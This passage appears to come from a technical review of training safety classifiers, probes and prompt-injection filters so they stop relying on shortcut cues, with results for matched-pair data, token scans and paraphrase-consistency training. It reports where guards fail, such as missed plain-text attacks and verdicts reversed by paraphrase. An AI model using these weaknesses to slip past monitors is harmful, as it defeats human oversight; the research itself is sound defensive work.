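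| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Attacks caught, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% | 76% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% | 91% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% | 74% |
| With both | 16% | 9% | 26% | 78% |

Each addition to the training data mainly fixed the shortcut it targeted. Clean twins hardly reduced false alarms on look-alikes, and look-alikes helped less than clean twins with the position problem. Harmless moments from other points in the clean runs were a poor substitute for the twins, lowering false alarms on twins only to 45%, so the harmless examples have to match on the cue itself.

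In applications they had trained on, the final probes caught a median 95% of successful attacks, compared with 91% for the same kind of classifier trained on the standard data. False alarms therefore fell without reducing recall in those applications. Part of this success may be because the simulation reuses one attacker account in each application, which a probe could learn to recognise. In new applications, the probes' scores were lower overall. At the default threshold, they flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probes. At a matched false positive rate, they beat the standard probes for only some models.

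*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model is processing a test or a request from real use. Ordinary probes classified more than 94% of real-use prompts as tests when the prompts had a benchmark's format. Probes trained on pairs that varied format and context separately learned to distinguish tests from real use. Von Klinski and colleagues used the same approach to build their more robust lie detector, separating truth from obedience in the training data.

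For text guards, *HaloGuard 1.0* applies the principle on a much larger scale, with about 1.26 million prompts in 46 languages. Every category of harmful request has a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the aim, and the same formats and framings appear on both sides. The developers saw the need for this after they translated only the harmful prompts in an early version, and the guard flagged a harmless Chinese sentence about the weather with near certainty. It had learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger.

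The finished guards averaged F1 scores of 90.9 and 92.1 on seven test sets, compared with 87.0 for the best other open guard. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the matched pairs, because the guards also differ in base model, amount of data and much else. The developers also used the training portions of WildGuard's data and ToxicChat, and the guards gained most on the test portions of those two collections. On OpenAI's moderation test set, which is not among the listed sources, the larger guard led the best other guard by 6.4 points and the smaller one by 2.7, so familiarity with the data is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

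*SafetyPairs* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison, though on images. It edited unsafe pictures to change only the feature that made them unsafe, then added the edited copies to training sets of 2 to 32 pictures per class. Image guards trained with the pairs had higher F1 and AUROC than guards trained with unpaired pictures.

### Cues that nobody has listed

Developers can match training data only to styles they know about. Karne's 24 unseen test sets give some idea of how a guard handles other styles, though 21 of them are rewordings from a single benchmark, SORRY-Bench. Training on both sides at three levels raised average recall on these sets from 44% to 55%. The guard still missed nearly half of the harmful requests, compared with 11% of the mild requests from its own benchmarks.

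The guard trained on harmful levels alone had higher recall on unseen harmful text, at 64%, but it isn't necessarily the better guard. It had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, which raises recall on a test set that contains only harmful requests. Its advantage was largest on persuasive framings (58% against 36%), where this shortcut would help most. Recall on unseen harmful text therefore needs to be read together with false alarms on harmless text in the same style.

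Lowering the threshold is another way to catch unfamiliar harm. If an operator can accept false alarms on 5% of ordinary traffic, the untouched Qwen3Guard catches 62% of the harm in the unseen sets, more than the guard trained on both sides catches at a 1% false alarm rate. The retrained guard catches 72% at 5%. Retraining helps more clearly on the mild requests, where the untouched guard catches only 68% even at a 10% false alarm rate.

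A developer can also search for cues instead of guessing them. *CAPTURE* (2025) builds harmless training prompts around trigger words from an existing list, but *InjecGuard* finds cues without one. It trains a filter for prompt injection, then runs the filter on each token in the vocabulary separately. A lone token can't contain an attack, so any token the filter flags must be a cue. *InjecGuard* then uses a language model to write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, adds them to the training data, and retrains the filter from scratch.

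The method worked well on the harmless sentences with trigger words in NotInject. The basic filter flagged 24.8% of them. Adding attacks in 17 formats, such as emails and tables, raised recall on attacks from 70% to 76% but raised these false alarms to 35.7%. Retraining the filter from scratch with the harmless texts added reduced false alarms to 12.7%, with recall at 77%. Continuing to train the existing filter on the new texts left false alarms at 31.9%, which suggests that this filter's shortcuts were hard to undo once learned. The scan can find only cues that work as single tokens, so it would not reveal that a filter tends to flag indirect wording or text near the end of a prompt.

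Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tried to cover many styles at once without naming any. They had a language model paraphrase answers, then fine-tuned six text guards to give every version of an answer the same score. With pᵢ as the guard's probability that version i is safe, and p* as a shared target, the loss is

(1/n) × Σᵢ |pᵢ − p*|

The training uses no human labels, so the target has to come from the guard's own scores, and a poor target can make the guard consistently wrong. Suppose three versions of a harmful answer get safety scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The mean is 0.6, so training towards it teaches the guard to pass the one version it had caught. Pinneri and Louizos found that averaging pushed scores towards "safe" and lowered accuracy. They therefore chose a lower target when a few versions scored unusually safe, and a higher one when a few scored unusually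 unsafe. With this rule, paraphrasing changed verdicts about 58% less often, and accuracy on a standard test rose slightly for five of the six guards.

The benefit carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. For answers that a guard had confidently judged unsafe, paraphrases reversed the verdict less often in all six guards. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, the share of these answers with at least one reversal fell from 58% to 37%. For answers confidently judged safe, reversals became more common in three of the six. It is also hard to select paraphrases automatically that keep the original meaning. In a separate test, only 64% of the sentence pairs that a language model accepted as equivalent had the same meaning. Making the model strict enough to raise that to 92% meant discarding more than nine tenths of the valid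 pairs.
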